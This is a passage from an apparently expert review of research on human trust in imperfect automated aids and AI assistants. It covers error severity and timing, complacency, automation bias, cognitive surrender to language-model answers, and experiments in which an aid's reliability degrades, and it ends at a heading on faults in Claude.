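Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, examined errors with different consequences. Their 364 participants imagined being either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children from harmful images. An AI classifier labelled 14 images and made either no mistakes or one, marking something harmless as dangerous. A separate group of 117 people had rated how severe each possible mistake would be.

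Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale after the last image. Trust averaged 3.35 when the classifier had made a minor mistake on that image and 2.72 when the mistake was severe. One participant wrote of the classifier, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." This reaction is reasonable, because an aid that is right 13 times out of 14 may still be a bad choice if its one mistake is disastrous, and a count of right and wrong answers doesn't show how severe the mistakes are.

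Freel and colleagues conclude that severe late errors did more harm in the military scenario, since individual comparisons reached statistical significance only there. This is weak evidence that the scenarios differed. The overall analysis found no significant effect of the scenario. Among the moderators, trust was also about half a point lower after a severe error at the end than in the group that saw no error, though this could be due to chance.

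#### Confident errors

Some aids display a confidence level with each recommendation. Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to track users' trust when these confidence levels were misleading. A few wrong answers shown with high confidence substantially damaged trust and performance, and recovery was very slow.

A strong reaction to an error made with high confidence can be justified. If an aid's confidence figures are accurate, an answer given with 95 per cent confidence is wrong only one time in 20, so a wrong answer at that level is evidence against the figures as well as the aid. A user who stops believing the figures also loses a way of deciding which recommendations to check.

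### How long the loss of trust lasts

Earlier studies disagreed about whether errors do more damage early or late, and Ebinger and colleagues convincingly attribute this to how trust was measured. Researchers who ask about trust only at the end will find that late errors are worse, because people have had no time to recover. Those who add up ratings from the whole session may find the opposite, because the total includes the long recovery from an early error but only the beginning of the recovery from a late one.

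The results of Freel and colleagues fit this explanation. Average trust was 3.01 when the mistake came last and 3.11 when it came first, but participants who saw it first then saw 13 correct labels, which could have restored their trust. A late error may therefore not cause a larger immediate drop in trust than an early one. The evidence that timing changed the effect of severity also became weaker (p = 0.08) when the researchers excluded participants who saw no error.

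The driving experiment avoided this problem by asking for trust ratings eight times during a drive of about 15 minutes. The car swerved strongly into the neighbouring lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time, either early or late in the drive. Ebinger and colleagues compared each driver's last rating before the failure with the first one after it. Trust fell by 30.9 per cent after an early failure and by 34.6 per cent after a late one. With only about 20 drivers in each group, a rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from a fall 12 percentage points larger after early failures to one 19 points larger after late failures, so timing may still matter.

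Among the 20 drivers whose car failed early, trust fell at the first failure, was already rising ten seconds after the second failure ended, and returned to its earlier level during the same drive. The recovery took longer than the fall.

In the spacecraft experiment, by contrast, participants who had seen an early error regained trust slowly over many correct diagnoses but never seemed to reach the level of those who had not seen one. Reichenbach and colleagues also found that a second error lowered trust less than the first.

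These results are compatible because the researchers measured recovery against different baselines. The drivers returned to their own earlier level of trust, but their study had no comparison group that completed the same drive without a failure. The spacecraft study compared its participants with people whose trust had kept growing. A user can regain all the trust she lost and still trust the aid less than she would have without the error. The Beta model also predicts this, because a failure stays in its running total. This lasting caution is not a defect if the aid does make mistakes.

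### When giving up the aid is right

An aid can be bad enough that people do better without it. The best-known rule of thumb comes from Wickens and Dixon (2007), who combined results from 20 earlier studies of imperfect alarms and diagnostic aids. They fitted a line relating each aid's reliability to how much it improved or worsened performance compared with having no aid. On that line, aids began to help at a reliability of about 70 per cent. Later papers, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, give the threshold as 70 to 75 per cent.

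This is an average across many tasks, and it cannot be the right threshold for every user. Suppose that when a person disagrees with the aid, she switches to its answer equally often whether it is right or wrong. Her accuracy then changes by

$$s \times (r - p)$$

where *r* is the aid's reliability, *p* is her accuracy alone, and *s* is how often she switches when they disagree. If she switches half the time, an aid with 75 per cent reliability adds 7.5 percentage points for someone who is right 60 per cent of the time and takes away 2.5 for someone who is right 80 per cent of the time. Under this assumption the threshold is simply the user's own accuracy. Someone who can recognise bad advice can benefit from an aid that is less reliable than she is.

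The formula leaves out the time and attention that advice takes up. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 36 students judged whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse. They worked without an aid, with one that was right 82 per cent of the time, and with one that was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. They gave correct answers more slowly with the 50 per cent aid than with no aid. The better aid made no clear difference to their overall speed.

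Giving up on an aid after noticing an error can be a mistake. For example, a laboratory technician classifies images of blood cells. She is right 80 per cent of the time by herself, and her aid is right 90 per cent of the time. The aid's first nine recommendations are correct, but she later learns that the tenth was wrong. She has 990 more images to classify.

| What she does | Correct answers out of 1,000 |
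|---|---|
| Follows the aid throughout | 900 |
| Follows the aid until its first error, then works alone | 801 |
| Works alone throughout | 800 |

If she drops the aid, she gets 99 fewer answers right, because her errors rise from about 10 per 100 images to about 20. An aid with 90 per cent reliability makes its first error after ten cases on average, so anyone who drops it after one mistake will soon lose almost all its benefit.

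The error alone may not have given her good reason to think the aid was worse than she was. Suppose she initially thinks the aid is equally likely to be 90 per cent or 70 per cent accurate. An error is three times as likely from the worse aid, but each success is slightly more likely from the better one. After nine successes and one error, the evidence still favours the better aid by about three to one. A second error on the next image would make the two about equally likely, and a third on the image after that would favour the worse aid by nearly three to one. It would then be sensible to stop using the aid, or at least to find out whether its reliability had fallen permanently.

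If the first recommendation had been wrong, the evidence would have favoured the worse aid by three to one, and she would have needed five correct recommendations in a row to reverse this. She can therefore reasonably be suspicious after an early error, as long as she keeps watching the aid's recommendations.

A noticed error is most useful when it shows the technician which kind of image the aid fails on, because she may then be able to ignore the aid on those images and keep following it on the rest. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 images are blurred, and the aid is right on 120 of those and on 780 of the 800 sharp ones. She is right 80 per cent of the time on both kinds. If she follows the aid on sharp images and her own judgment on blurred ones, she gets 940 right, which is more than either would get right alone.

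The consequences of errors could change her decision too. She would make 200 errors by herself and the aid would make 100, so she would do better to work alone if each of the aid's errors did more than twice as much harm as one of hers. All these calculations assume that she notices every error. If she noticed only half of them, an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time would appear right 85 per cent of the time, and she would keep using it even though it was worse than she was.

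## Why users miss a machine's errors

To notice an error before acting on it, a user has to compare the aid's recommendation with other information, see that the two conflict, and believe the other information rather than the aid. If *c*, *s* and *w* are the probabilities of these steps, each given that the previous one succeeded, her detection rate is

$$d = c \times s \times w$$

A user who completes each of the three steps 80 per cent of the time catches about half of the aid's errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). She may learn of some of the rest later if someone tells her how the case turned out.

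Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found signs of three kinds of failure among people who followed wrong advice. Some had checked too little, some had looked at the contradictory information without taking it in, and some had seen it and discounted it. Checking too little seems to be the most common failure. In two earlier studies they describe, participants used a simulated life-support system, and 21 per cent in one study and 75 per cent in the other accepted a wrong diagnosis. Few of the people who had looked at all the relevant information made this mistake.

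Complacency, or checking a system less after it has worked well, lowers *c*. Automation bias can lower *w*, but it overlaps with complacency because it also includes cases where the user follows the advice without looking for contrary evidence.

### Attention on other tasks

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on complacency. According to *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults used a simple flight simulator. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges. In every ten-minute block, a gauge drifted from its normal position 16 times. The computer usually corrected the drift. When it failed to, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drift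 and press a key.

For some participants, the computer caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block. For others, it caught 9 in every block. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9. Everyone knew that the computer was imperfect and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

The two groups did not differ clearly in the first block. In every later block, people using a computer whose reliability changed caught more of its failures than people using one whose reliability stayed constant. Their detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the computer off, so participants had to catch every fault themselves. The constant group improved but still did worse than the other group.

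In a second experiment, people only had to watch the gauges, and they caught the failures very efficiently whether or not reliability was constant. So people could see the faults when they looked, and the other tasks in the first experiment had drawn their attention away. Parasuraman and Manzey's later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

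It is less clear why constant reliability made things worse. The researchers suggest that people form a fixed impression of a system early on and keep it if nothing changes. The number of failures doesn't seem to explain the result, because people whose computer missed seven faults in every block did no better than people whose computer missed two. However, each of these subgroups probably had only six people, too few to rule out a moderate difference. The lack of feedback may have contributed. If a participant missed a fault, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so someone who rarely looked saw few failures and had little reason to look more often.

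### Missing advice and wrong advice

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, studied two kinds of mistake that people make with an imperfect aid: errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the aid gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which they act on its wrong advice. Participants flew a simulated flight with or without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. All participants could read the instruments, which were always right.

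When the computer failed to announce an event, participants using it responded correctly only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for participants without it. When it recommended a wrong action, its users followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it. The computer was right most of the time, but when it failed, people performed worse than they would have without it.

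Users may expect one kind of failure more than the other, so these figures do not show that wrong advice is generally harder to resist than missing advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) point out this problem with earlier comparisons in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. In their own experiment, participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system. Two groups had an aid that gave perfect advice for several trials, then unexpectedly gave one group a wrong diagnosis and the other none. A third group never had an aid.

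While the aid was right, people who had it made faster and more accurate diagnoses with a lower workload. When it first failed, their speed and accuracy fell and their workload rose. Accuracy fell much further when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis than when it gave none. People given no diagnosis took longer but were only somewhat less accurate.

One likely reason is that these people could see that the advice had stopped and that they had to make the diagnosis themselves, whereas a wrong diagnosis looked just like the earlier correct ones. In the flight simulation, nothing showed people that an alert was missing, which may be why they missed so many unannounced events.

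The damage may also depend on how much of the decision the aid takes over. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots dealt with ice on a simulated aircraft. One aid identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and the other also recommended what to do. When the aids were wrong, both left pilots worse off than no aid, but the one that recommended an action did more harm. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) compares tall trees, which fall harder than short ones, to automation that helps when it is right and hurts when it fails.

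The evidence is mixed on whether complacency and automation bias increase with the degree of automation. Manzey and colleagues gave engineering students one of three aids, ranging from one that only diagnosed faults to one that also carried out the whole response once the student agreed. Students showed both complacency and automation bias with all three aids, but neither clearly increased as the aid did more.

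### False alarms and misses

An alarm can be wrong by sounding when nothing is the matter or by staying silent when something is. Users notice the first kind of error more easily because an alarm calls for a response. A nurse who goes to a patient's bed and finds nothing wrong knows that the alarm was false. If the alarm stays silent while a patient's condition worsens, she can't tell from the silence that anything is wrong.

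Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings*, distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in a narrower sense than usual, is carrying on as normal when it does not. A nurse can show little compliance but a lot of reliance if she ignores most alarms but still assumes that a patient is fine when none sounds.

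This combination can arise from what she is able to observe. Suppose a monitor assesses 1,000 situations, of which 20 are dangerous.

| | Alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 18 | 2 |
| **Harmless** | 30 | 950 |

If the nurse responds to every alarm and checks 5 per cent of the patients for whom the monitor is silent, she will discover all 30 false alarms but has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding even one of the two patients the monitor missed. She will correctly conclude that alarms are often wrong (30 times out of 48) and that silence almost never is. But if she then starts to answer alarms slowly, she endangers the 18 patients the monitor correctly identified, and because she trusts its silence, she will probably miss the other two.

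Wickens and colleagues note that in alerting systems, false alarms have caused more problems for people's use of automation than misses have. This makes sense if users mostly respond to the errors they notice. But false alarms may not do more harm overall, since a single miss can be much more serious than a wasted trip to a patient's bedside. A designer who reduces false alarms by making a patient monitor less sensitive will probably receive fewer complaints, but the monitor will also miss more of the dangerous cases.

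### The reliability paradox

The more reliable an aid is, the less a user gains by checking it. She may therefore check less often and catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. After a long run of correct advice, she has reason to expect the next recommendation to be right, and she has had little practice at recognising a wrong one.

Checking less can be perfectly sensible. Checking a recommendation saves time on average if

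$$(1-r) \times s \times L > k$$

where *r* is the aid's reliability, *s* is the chance that a check reveals an existing error, *L* is the time lost if she misses the error, and *k* is the time a check takes. Suppose a bookkeeper uses software that sorts invoices into categories. A check takes two minutes and reveals 80 per cent of errors, and each missed error later costs her an hour. Checking is worth her time only if the software is wrong more than about 4 per cent of the time. If she checks every invoice when this saves time and none when it does not, the results are as follows.

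| Software's reliability | Errors per 1,000 invoices | Does she check? | Errors she misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | Yes | 20 |
| 97% | 30 | No | 30 |
| 98% | 20 | No | 20 |
| 99% | 10 | No | 10 |

When she stops checking, she goes from catching 80 per cent of the software's errors to catching none. As reliability improves from 90 to 97 per cent, the software's errors fall from 100 to 30, but the number that end up in the accounts rises from 20 to 30. She still saves time overall. Reliability has to exceed 98 per cent before she misses fewer errors than she did at 90 per cent. Real users probably reduce their checking more gradually, so the effect on the number of missed errors may be smaller or absent.

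A bookkeeper may suffer the consequences of her own missed errors, but if a doctor saves two minutes by not checking a recommendation, the patient may suffer them instead. A level of checking that suits the user can therefore be far too low for everyone else.

Most human-factors researchers had thought that automation bias occurs only when people have several tasks to do at once. Lyell and Coiera's systematic review of 40 studies, *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (2016), also found it in single tasks, typically diagnostic ones where the aid's answer was hard to verify. In the calculation above, difficult verification raises *k* and probably lowers *s*, so the user has less reason to check even if nothing else needs her attention. It takes little effort to see whether a gauge has drifted, which may be why people in the second gauge experiment did so well. The reviewers caution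 that few of the studies tested whether errors were significantly more frequent with the aid than in a control condition.

The experiment with alternating reliability does not directly support the paradox, because participants with the more reliable computer did not catch a clearly smaller share of its failures. But the experiment compared only 56 and 88 per cent reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that complacency could limit performance after a total failure if reliability were between 99 and 100 per cent, but they did not test this.

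### Advice that confirms the user's own mistake

An aid that makes the same mistake as the user gives the user no reason to look again. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this incorrect reassurance in *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*. In their example, a pharmacist fills a bottle with the wrong medicine, and an AI system scans the bottle and misidentifies the contents as the medicine on the prescription.

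The researchers tested the idea with 35 students. In each of 60 trials, a student saw a three-dimensional object and tried to find the same object, rotated, among five pictures. The aid then showed which object it recognised in the chosen picture, and the student decided whether the choice was right. Afterwards, the screen showed the correct answer.

The researchers compared two situations in which the student chose the wrong picture and the aid misidentified it. In the first, the aid identified the picture as some third object. In the second, it identified the picture as the object the student was looking for, and so confirmed the wrong choice.

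| | Aid recognised another object | Aid confirmed the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62.7% | 24.2% |
| Time to decide | 4.8 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Average change in trust | −0.8 | −7.0 |

The large difference in correct decisions exaggerates how much more persuasive the aid was when it agreed with students. When it recognised some third object, its output still correctly implied that the student had chosen the wrong picture, so students who went along with it reached the correct decision by luck. Students accepted the aid's implied verdict about 63 per cent of the time when it contradicted them and up to 76 per cent of the time when it agreed with them, which is a smaller difference. However, the quicker decisions also suggest that they examined a confirmation less carefully.

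Students lost more trust in the aid after it incorrectly reassured them, but only because they learned the correct answer straight away. (The paper's text gives a larger difference in trust than the averages in its table imply.) Without this feedback, a student would have seen only that the aid agreed with her, and might well have trusted it more.

A second check by a machine adds least when the machine tends to make the same mistakes as the person. Suppose a pharmacist fills one bottle in 100 wrongly, the scanner misses 5 per cent of wrong bottles, and she never questions a confirmation. Five wrong bottles in every 10,000 filled will then get through. But if two medicines look alike, both the pharmacist and the scanner are more likely to confuse them, so the scanner may miss far more than 5 per cent of her actual mistakes.

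### Cognitive surrender

Language models can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people delegate part of a task but keep thinking about the result.

The experiments used seven questions from a reasoning test, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind easily. In a well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

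In the first experiment, 121 people answered the questions alone and 238 could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. The experiment tested how people respond to errors the researchers had planted, so the model's age matters less than it would in a test of its accuracy.

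People consulted the assistant on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with access to the assistant got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. These two scores include questions on which they did not consult it.

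The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have made the planted errors without it. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. If people who did not consult the assistant were right 45.8 per cent of the time, those who did must have been right only about 19 per cent of the time when it was wrong. On this estimate, wrong advice led them to miss about three in five of the questions they would otherwise have got right. The true share may be smaller, since people probably consulted the assistant more often on questions they found hard.

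Shaw and Nave did not observe how carefully people thought. Across their three experiments, people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong followed its answer in 73.2 per cent of cases, and Shaw and Nave counted every such case as surrender. That would include someone who worked through the explanation and found it convincing, or someone who had already arrived at the same wrong answer.

Access to the assistant also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. They rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every question, people were about equally confident whether the assistant was set to give right or wrong answers, so their confidence was little help in spotting bad advice. People who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow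 its wrong answers.

### Time pressure and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, there was no sign that time pressure led people to accept more wrong advice. Some participants had 30 seconds for each question and others had as long as they wanted. Among those who consulted the assistant, people under time pressure followed 72.3 per cent of its wrong answers, and people without a time limit followed 74.6 per cent.

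Time pressure made it harder to find the right answer. On a question without the assistant, accuracy was 46.9 per cent with no time limit and 32.6 per cent with one. Across all three experiments combined, people under time pressure replaced 6.2 per cent of wrong recommendations with a correct answer, about 12 percentage points less than without time pressure. They rejected another 13.8 per cent without answering correctly, an increase of about 8 points. Some of these people may have run out of time. Users who cannot work out the answer themselves have less to compare the advice with, even if they suspect an error.

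In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent among people who received neither money nor feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2 against 87.6 per cent), so they were better at telling good advice from bad. The same people received both money and feedback, so the experiment cannot show how much the feedback contributed. Some of the improvement probably came from greater effort, since they also did much better on the question they answered without the assistant.

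Even with financial incentives and feedback, people followed more than half of the assistant's wrong answers. The assistant was wrong about half the time, but seven questions may have been too few for people to learn how unreliable it was.

Outside experiments, feedback often comes late or not at all. A radiologist may hear about a missed tumour a year later, when she no longer remembers what the aid recommended. A loan officer who follows wrong advice to refuse an applicant will never find out that the applicant would have repaid the loan. She does find out about some of the bad loans the aid told her to approve, so she will learn more about its wrong approvals than its wrong refusals.

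### Consistent answers from a failing model

A user who cannot check an answer may judge it by how it reads, or ask again to see whether it changes. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) shows that these signs can mislead. The study tested language models in conversations of 100 turns. In each turn, the model received new information, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and had to answer a question about the current situation. A separate program calculated the correct answers.

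Şenol measured the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2024, along with three signs of quality. Stability is how similar the text is when the model answers the same question several times. Consistency is how often those attempts give the same answer, and coherence is whether successive steps of reasoning avoid contradicting each other.

| GPT-4o-mini | At the start | At the end |
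|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |

By the end of the conversations, the model was right 8 per cent of the time, but two attempts at the same question still gave the same answer nearly two-thirds of the time. Most of the loss in accuracy came in the first 20 turns. Accuracy also collapsed in conversations whose difficulty stayed the same, so harder questions did not cause the loss.

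Şenol's explanation is that a model can misread the situation and then reason consistently from that mistake. If it miscounts the crates in a warehouse at turn 7, it may use the wrong total at turn 8 and give much the same answer every time someone asks. When Şenol replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state, GPT-4o-mini was right 65 per cent of the time over turns 21 to 100, compared with 9 per cent with the full history. The summary was also much shorter than the history, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of earlier mistakes from that of a long conversation.

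No people took part, so the study does not show how many users would have noticed the errors. It also tested fairly weak models. GPT-4o-mini was two years old. The other two, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, lost accuracy in the same way, but Şenol did not measure their stability or consistency in the long conversations. Şenol left out a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, because it answered even the hardest questions too easily for the study's design. Newer models may keep track of such conversations much better, but users would still need a way to check the answers other than asking again.

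## Experiments in which the aid gets worse during use

Şenol's test of failing language models involved no users, but other researchers have lowered an aid's reliability while people were relying on it. A lasting fall in reliability is called degradation. Users should rely on the aid less from then on, whereas after an isolated error they may do best to carry on much as before. The first error looks the same in both cases, so users have to wait for more evidence to tell which has happened.

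How long she has to wait depends mainly on how far reliability has fallen. Suppose she sees every outcome and, like the laboratory technician, starts out thinking the two possible levels of reliability are equally likely. If reliability has fallen from 80 to 20 per cent, the odds in favour of the lower level typically reach 20 to 1 after about four cases. If it has fallen from 90 to 80 per cent, reaching those odds typically takes nearly 70. Real users don't know the possible levels in advance and will usually need longer.

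Researchers can use a sudden, large drop in the aid's reliability to measure the immediate loss of trust and any recovery, but they learn little from it about small drops. They can use a gradual decline to test whether trust falls as quickly as reliability. However, people also become more practised and more tired during the session, so researchers usually add a second group whose aid improves. If they also ask participants for an answer before showing the advice, they can distinguish changes in reliance from changes in how well people do the task. Researchers did not directly ask participants in any of the experiments described below whether the aid had changed, so trust ratings and behaviour are only indirect evidence that participants noticed.

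### A sudden fall in a chess experiment

*Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 100 people who knew the rules of chess solved 30 puzzles with an AI assistant. For each puzzle, participants chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and then made their final move. The screen showed whether the final move was advantageous, and participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. They gained five points for an advantageous move and lost five for a disadvantageous one.

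For half of the participants, the AI suggested the best move 80 per cent of the time in the first 20 puzzles and only 20 per cent of the time in the last ten. The rest of the time, it suggested the seventh-best move, which was always disadvantageous. For the other half, the AI started badly and improved. The AI's performance changed without notice, so participants had to discover the change from their results, according to the research group's web page on the project, Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*.

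Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed these data to find out how much of people's performance survives when an aid gets worse. These are the results for the group whose AI deteriorated:

| Puzzles | AI's accuracy | Share of final moves that were advantageous | Relative to puzzles 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 80% | .696 | 1.00 |
| 21–25 | 20% | .208 | 0.30 |
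| 26–30 | 20% | .328 | 0.47 |

Just after the AI got worse, participants did about as badly as the AI. The moves they chose before seeing its suggestions showed no comparable change in quality (p = 0.67), so harder puzzles or tiredness probably do not explain why participants did worse.

#### Deepest and accumulated loss

Liu's two measures of loss both start from performance relative to the period before the drop, which is the last column of the table. If $p_k$ is relative performance in period *k* and there are *K* periods after the drop, the deepest loss *D* and the accumulated loss *L* are

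$$D = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \min_k p_k\right) \qquad L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\left(0,\; 1 - p_k\right)$$

In the chess data, *D* is .701, calculated from the first five puzzles after the drop. *L* is the average of .701 and .529, which is .615. Liu mostly reports 1 − *L*, the part that remains, which is .385 (95 per cent interval .322 to .455).

Accumulated loss depends on how quickly people recover, but deepest loss does not. If someone performs at half her earlier level for one period and returns to normal for the next three, her deepest loss is .50 and her accumulated loss is .125. If she stays at half for all four periods, both losses are .50.

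The result also depends on the baseline. The surviving part rose from .385 to .443 when Liu used all of the first 20 puzzles as the baseline instead of puzzles 11 to 20. This implies that only about half of people's moves in the first ten puzzles were advantageous, so people were still improving, perhaps because they were learning to rely on the AI.

#### How many people recovered

Liu also counted how many participants were back to at least 90 per cent of their own baseline in the last five puzzles. Four (8.3 per cent) of the 48 people whose baseline was high enough for a stable ratio (at least .30) reached this level. These four may just have been lucky. Someone with a baseline of .70 needed four advantageous moves out of five, and someone with a baseline of .60 needed three. A person with the group's average chance of .328 on each puzzle would make at least four about 4 per cent of the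 time and at least three about 20 per cent of the time.

The other 44 people didn't necessarily adapt badly, because many of them may have had no way to reach the target. Their baseline included the help of a good AI. After the drop, the best possible response was to accept the one good suggestion in five and play one's own move otherwise. A participant who did this would still have needed to find an advantageous move alone on about 53 per cent of puzzles to reach 90 per cent of the average baseline. Liu doesn't report how often the unaided moves were advantageous, so the loss of useful help can't be separated from the harm done by bad advice.

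Another of Liu's analyses shows why it matters how people answer before they see advice. In a trip-planning experiment, the share of correct final answers after wrong advice ranged from .209 to .721 across six versions of the task. Most of that difference existed before people saw the advice, which lowered accuracy by only .016 on average. Comparing people's final moves with their own first moves would make the chess result much easier to interpret.

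There is also some doubt that the improvement from .208 to .328 reflects adaptation. At 20 per cent accuracy, a set of five puzzles contains one good suggestion on average. If everyone saw the same sequence and more of the good suggestions came in the last five puzzles, scores would have risen even if nobody had adapted. The comparison with the other group doesn't settle this, because that group's AI improved when the first group's AI got worse, so the difference between the groups reflects both changes. A group whose AI stayed at 80 per cent would have been a better control.

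A low loss, like a high RSR, can also simply mean that a person ignores most advice, right or wrong. In data on judgments about art, Liu found that people who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. Liu recommends reporting performance with a reliable aid alongside the losses.

#### Blaming oneself for the AI's errors

*Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the original analysis of the experiment, found that people's confidence in themselves, rather than in the AI, guided whether they accepted its suggestions. People often blamed themselves for bad results, which made them less sure of their own chess, so they kept relying on the AI that was causing them.

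The feedback may have encouraged this. A participant who gave up her own move for a bad suggestion learned that the final move was bad, but not whether her first choice would have been better. The average improvement in the last five puzzles, if it was real, suggests that at least some participants broke this pattern.

Carnegie Mellon University also describes a related experiment in which people designed trusses, the frameworks of bars that support roofs and bridges. Their confidence in the AI changed when it performed poorly but not when it performed well. Their self-confidence fell when the AI's accuracy changed, even if it improved.

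### Gradual changes in reliability

Three experiments from Dalhousie University in Canada used almost the same task. Participants judged whether an image contained more orange or more blue, and an automatic aid recommended an answer. The two colours were in a ratio of 51 to 49. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other, in steps of 10 points every 50 trials. Participants rated their trust every ten trials.

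Rittenberg and colleagues published the first of these experiments in the journal *Human Factors* in 2024. They warned participants that the aid's accuracy could vary, but did not tell them when it changed or show them the correct answers. Trust fell after a delay among people whose aid was getting worse. It also fell among people whose aid was getting better, even though their answers improved.

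In a follow-up, the aid started at 70 per cent and improved to 100 per cent, and trust rose with it before levelling off. Perhaps a very poor start does lasting damage to trust. The evidence for this is limited because the researchers recruited the second group separately. That group also trusted its aid less at first than the earlier group had trusted a worse one, which suggests the groups differed in other ways.

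Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the experiment but asked people for an answer both before and after the advice. They analysed 80 people, after excluding 59 others whose own answers were little better than chance. Average trust did not clearly change in either the group whose aid improved or the group whose aid got worse. Reliance was measured by how often people switched to the aid's answer when it disagreed with theirs. They switched slightly more often as the aid improved and slightly less often as it got worse. Neither trend was clear on its own, but the two trends clearly differed (p < 0.001).

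Reliance fell by an estimated three or so percentage points per block, or roughly 15 points in total, while the aid's accuracy fell from 100 to 50 per cent, no better than chance. Participants still received no feedback, but they could see how often the aid disagreed with them. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time alone will disagree with a perfect aid on 30 per cent of images and with a 50 per cent aid on half of them. This increase in disagreement is a weak clue, and a user who notices it may conclude that her own judgment has worsened.

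#### Adding feedback

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, tested whether people had failed to adjust their trust only because they couldn't see the aid's mistakes. They showed another 80 people the correct answer after every trial, so participants whose aid was getting worse saw no errors in the first 50 trials and about 25 in the last 50.

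Their trust still showed no clear change over time in either group, although one sentence in the paper's discussion says that it fell in both. People who had started with a perfect aid reported higher trust throughout. By the end, their aid was right only half the time and the other group's was always right, yet they apparently still trusted theirs more on average. The size of this difference is uncertain, partly because the statistical test seems to have treated repeated ratings from the same person as independent.

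| | Saw correct answers? | Trust as the aid improved from 50% | Trust as the aid worsened from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | No | Fell | Fell |
| Holland and colleagues | No | No clear change | No clear change |
| Holland and Neyedli | Yes | No clear change | No clear change |

Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback stabilised trust, which had fallen in the first experiment. But trust was just as stable in the second experiment, where nobody received feedback. Recruitment could also explain the difference, because most participants in the first experiment came from a university's psychology pool, whereas the other two experiments recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

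In all three experiments, people's final accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability. This shows only that people used the aid to some extent, although Holland and Neyedli read it as a sign of complacency in their own experiment. Suppose someone is right 70 per cent of the time alone and switches to the aid's answer in half of the cases where they disagree. She will be right 85 per cent of the time with a perfect aid and 60 per cent of the time with one that is right half the time, even though she relies on both equally. The 15-point fall in the second experiment is better evidence, and it suggests people adjusted in the right direction but far too little.

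Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, by contrast, report that people could perceive how accurate a system was and adjusted their trust accordingly. Trust rose when accuracy was above about 70 per cent and fell when it was below. The colour experiments may have made this unusually hard because the changes came in small steps. As in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, some participants may also have tired of giving the same rating thirty times.

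### Faults in Claude in 2025 and 2026

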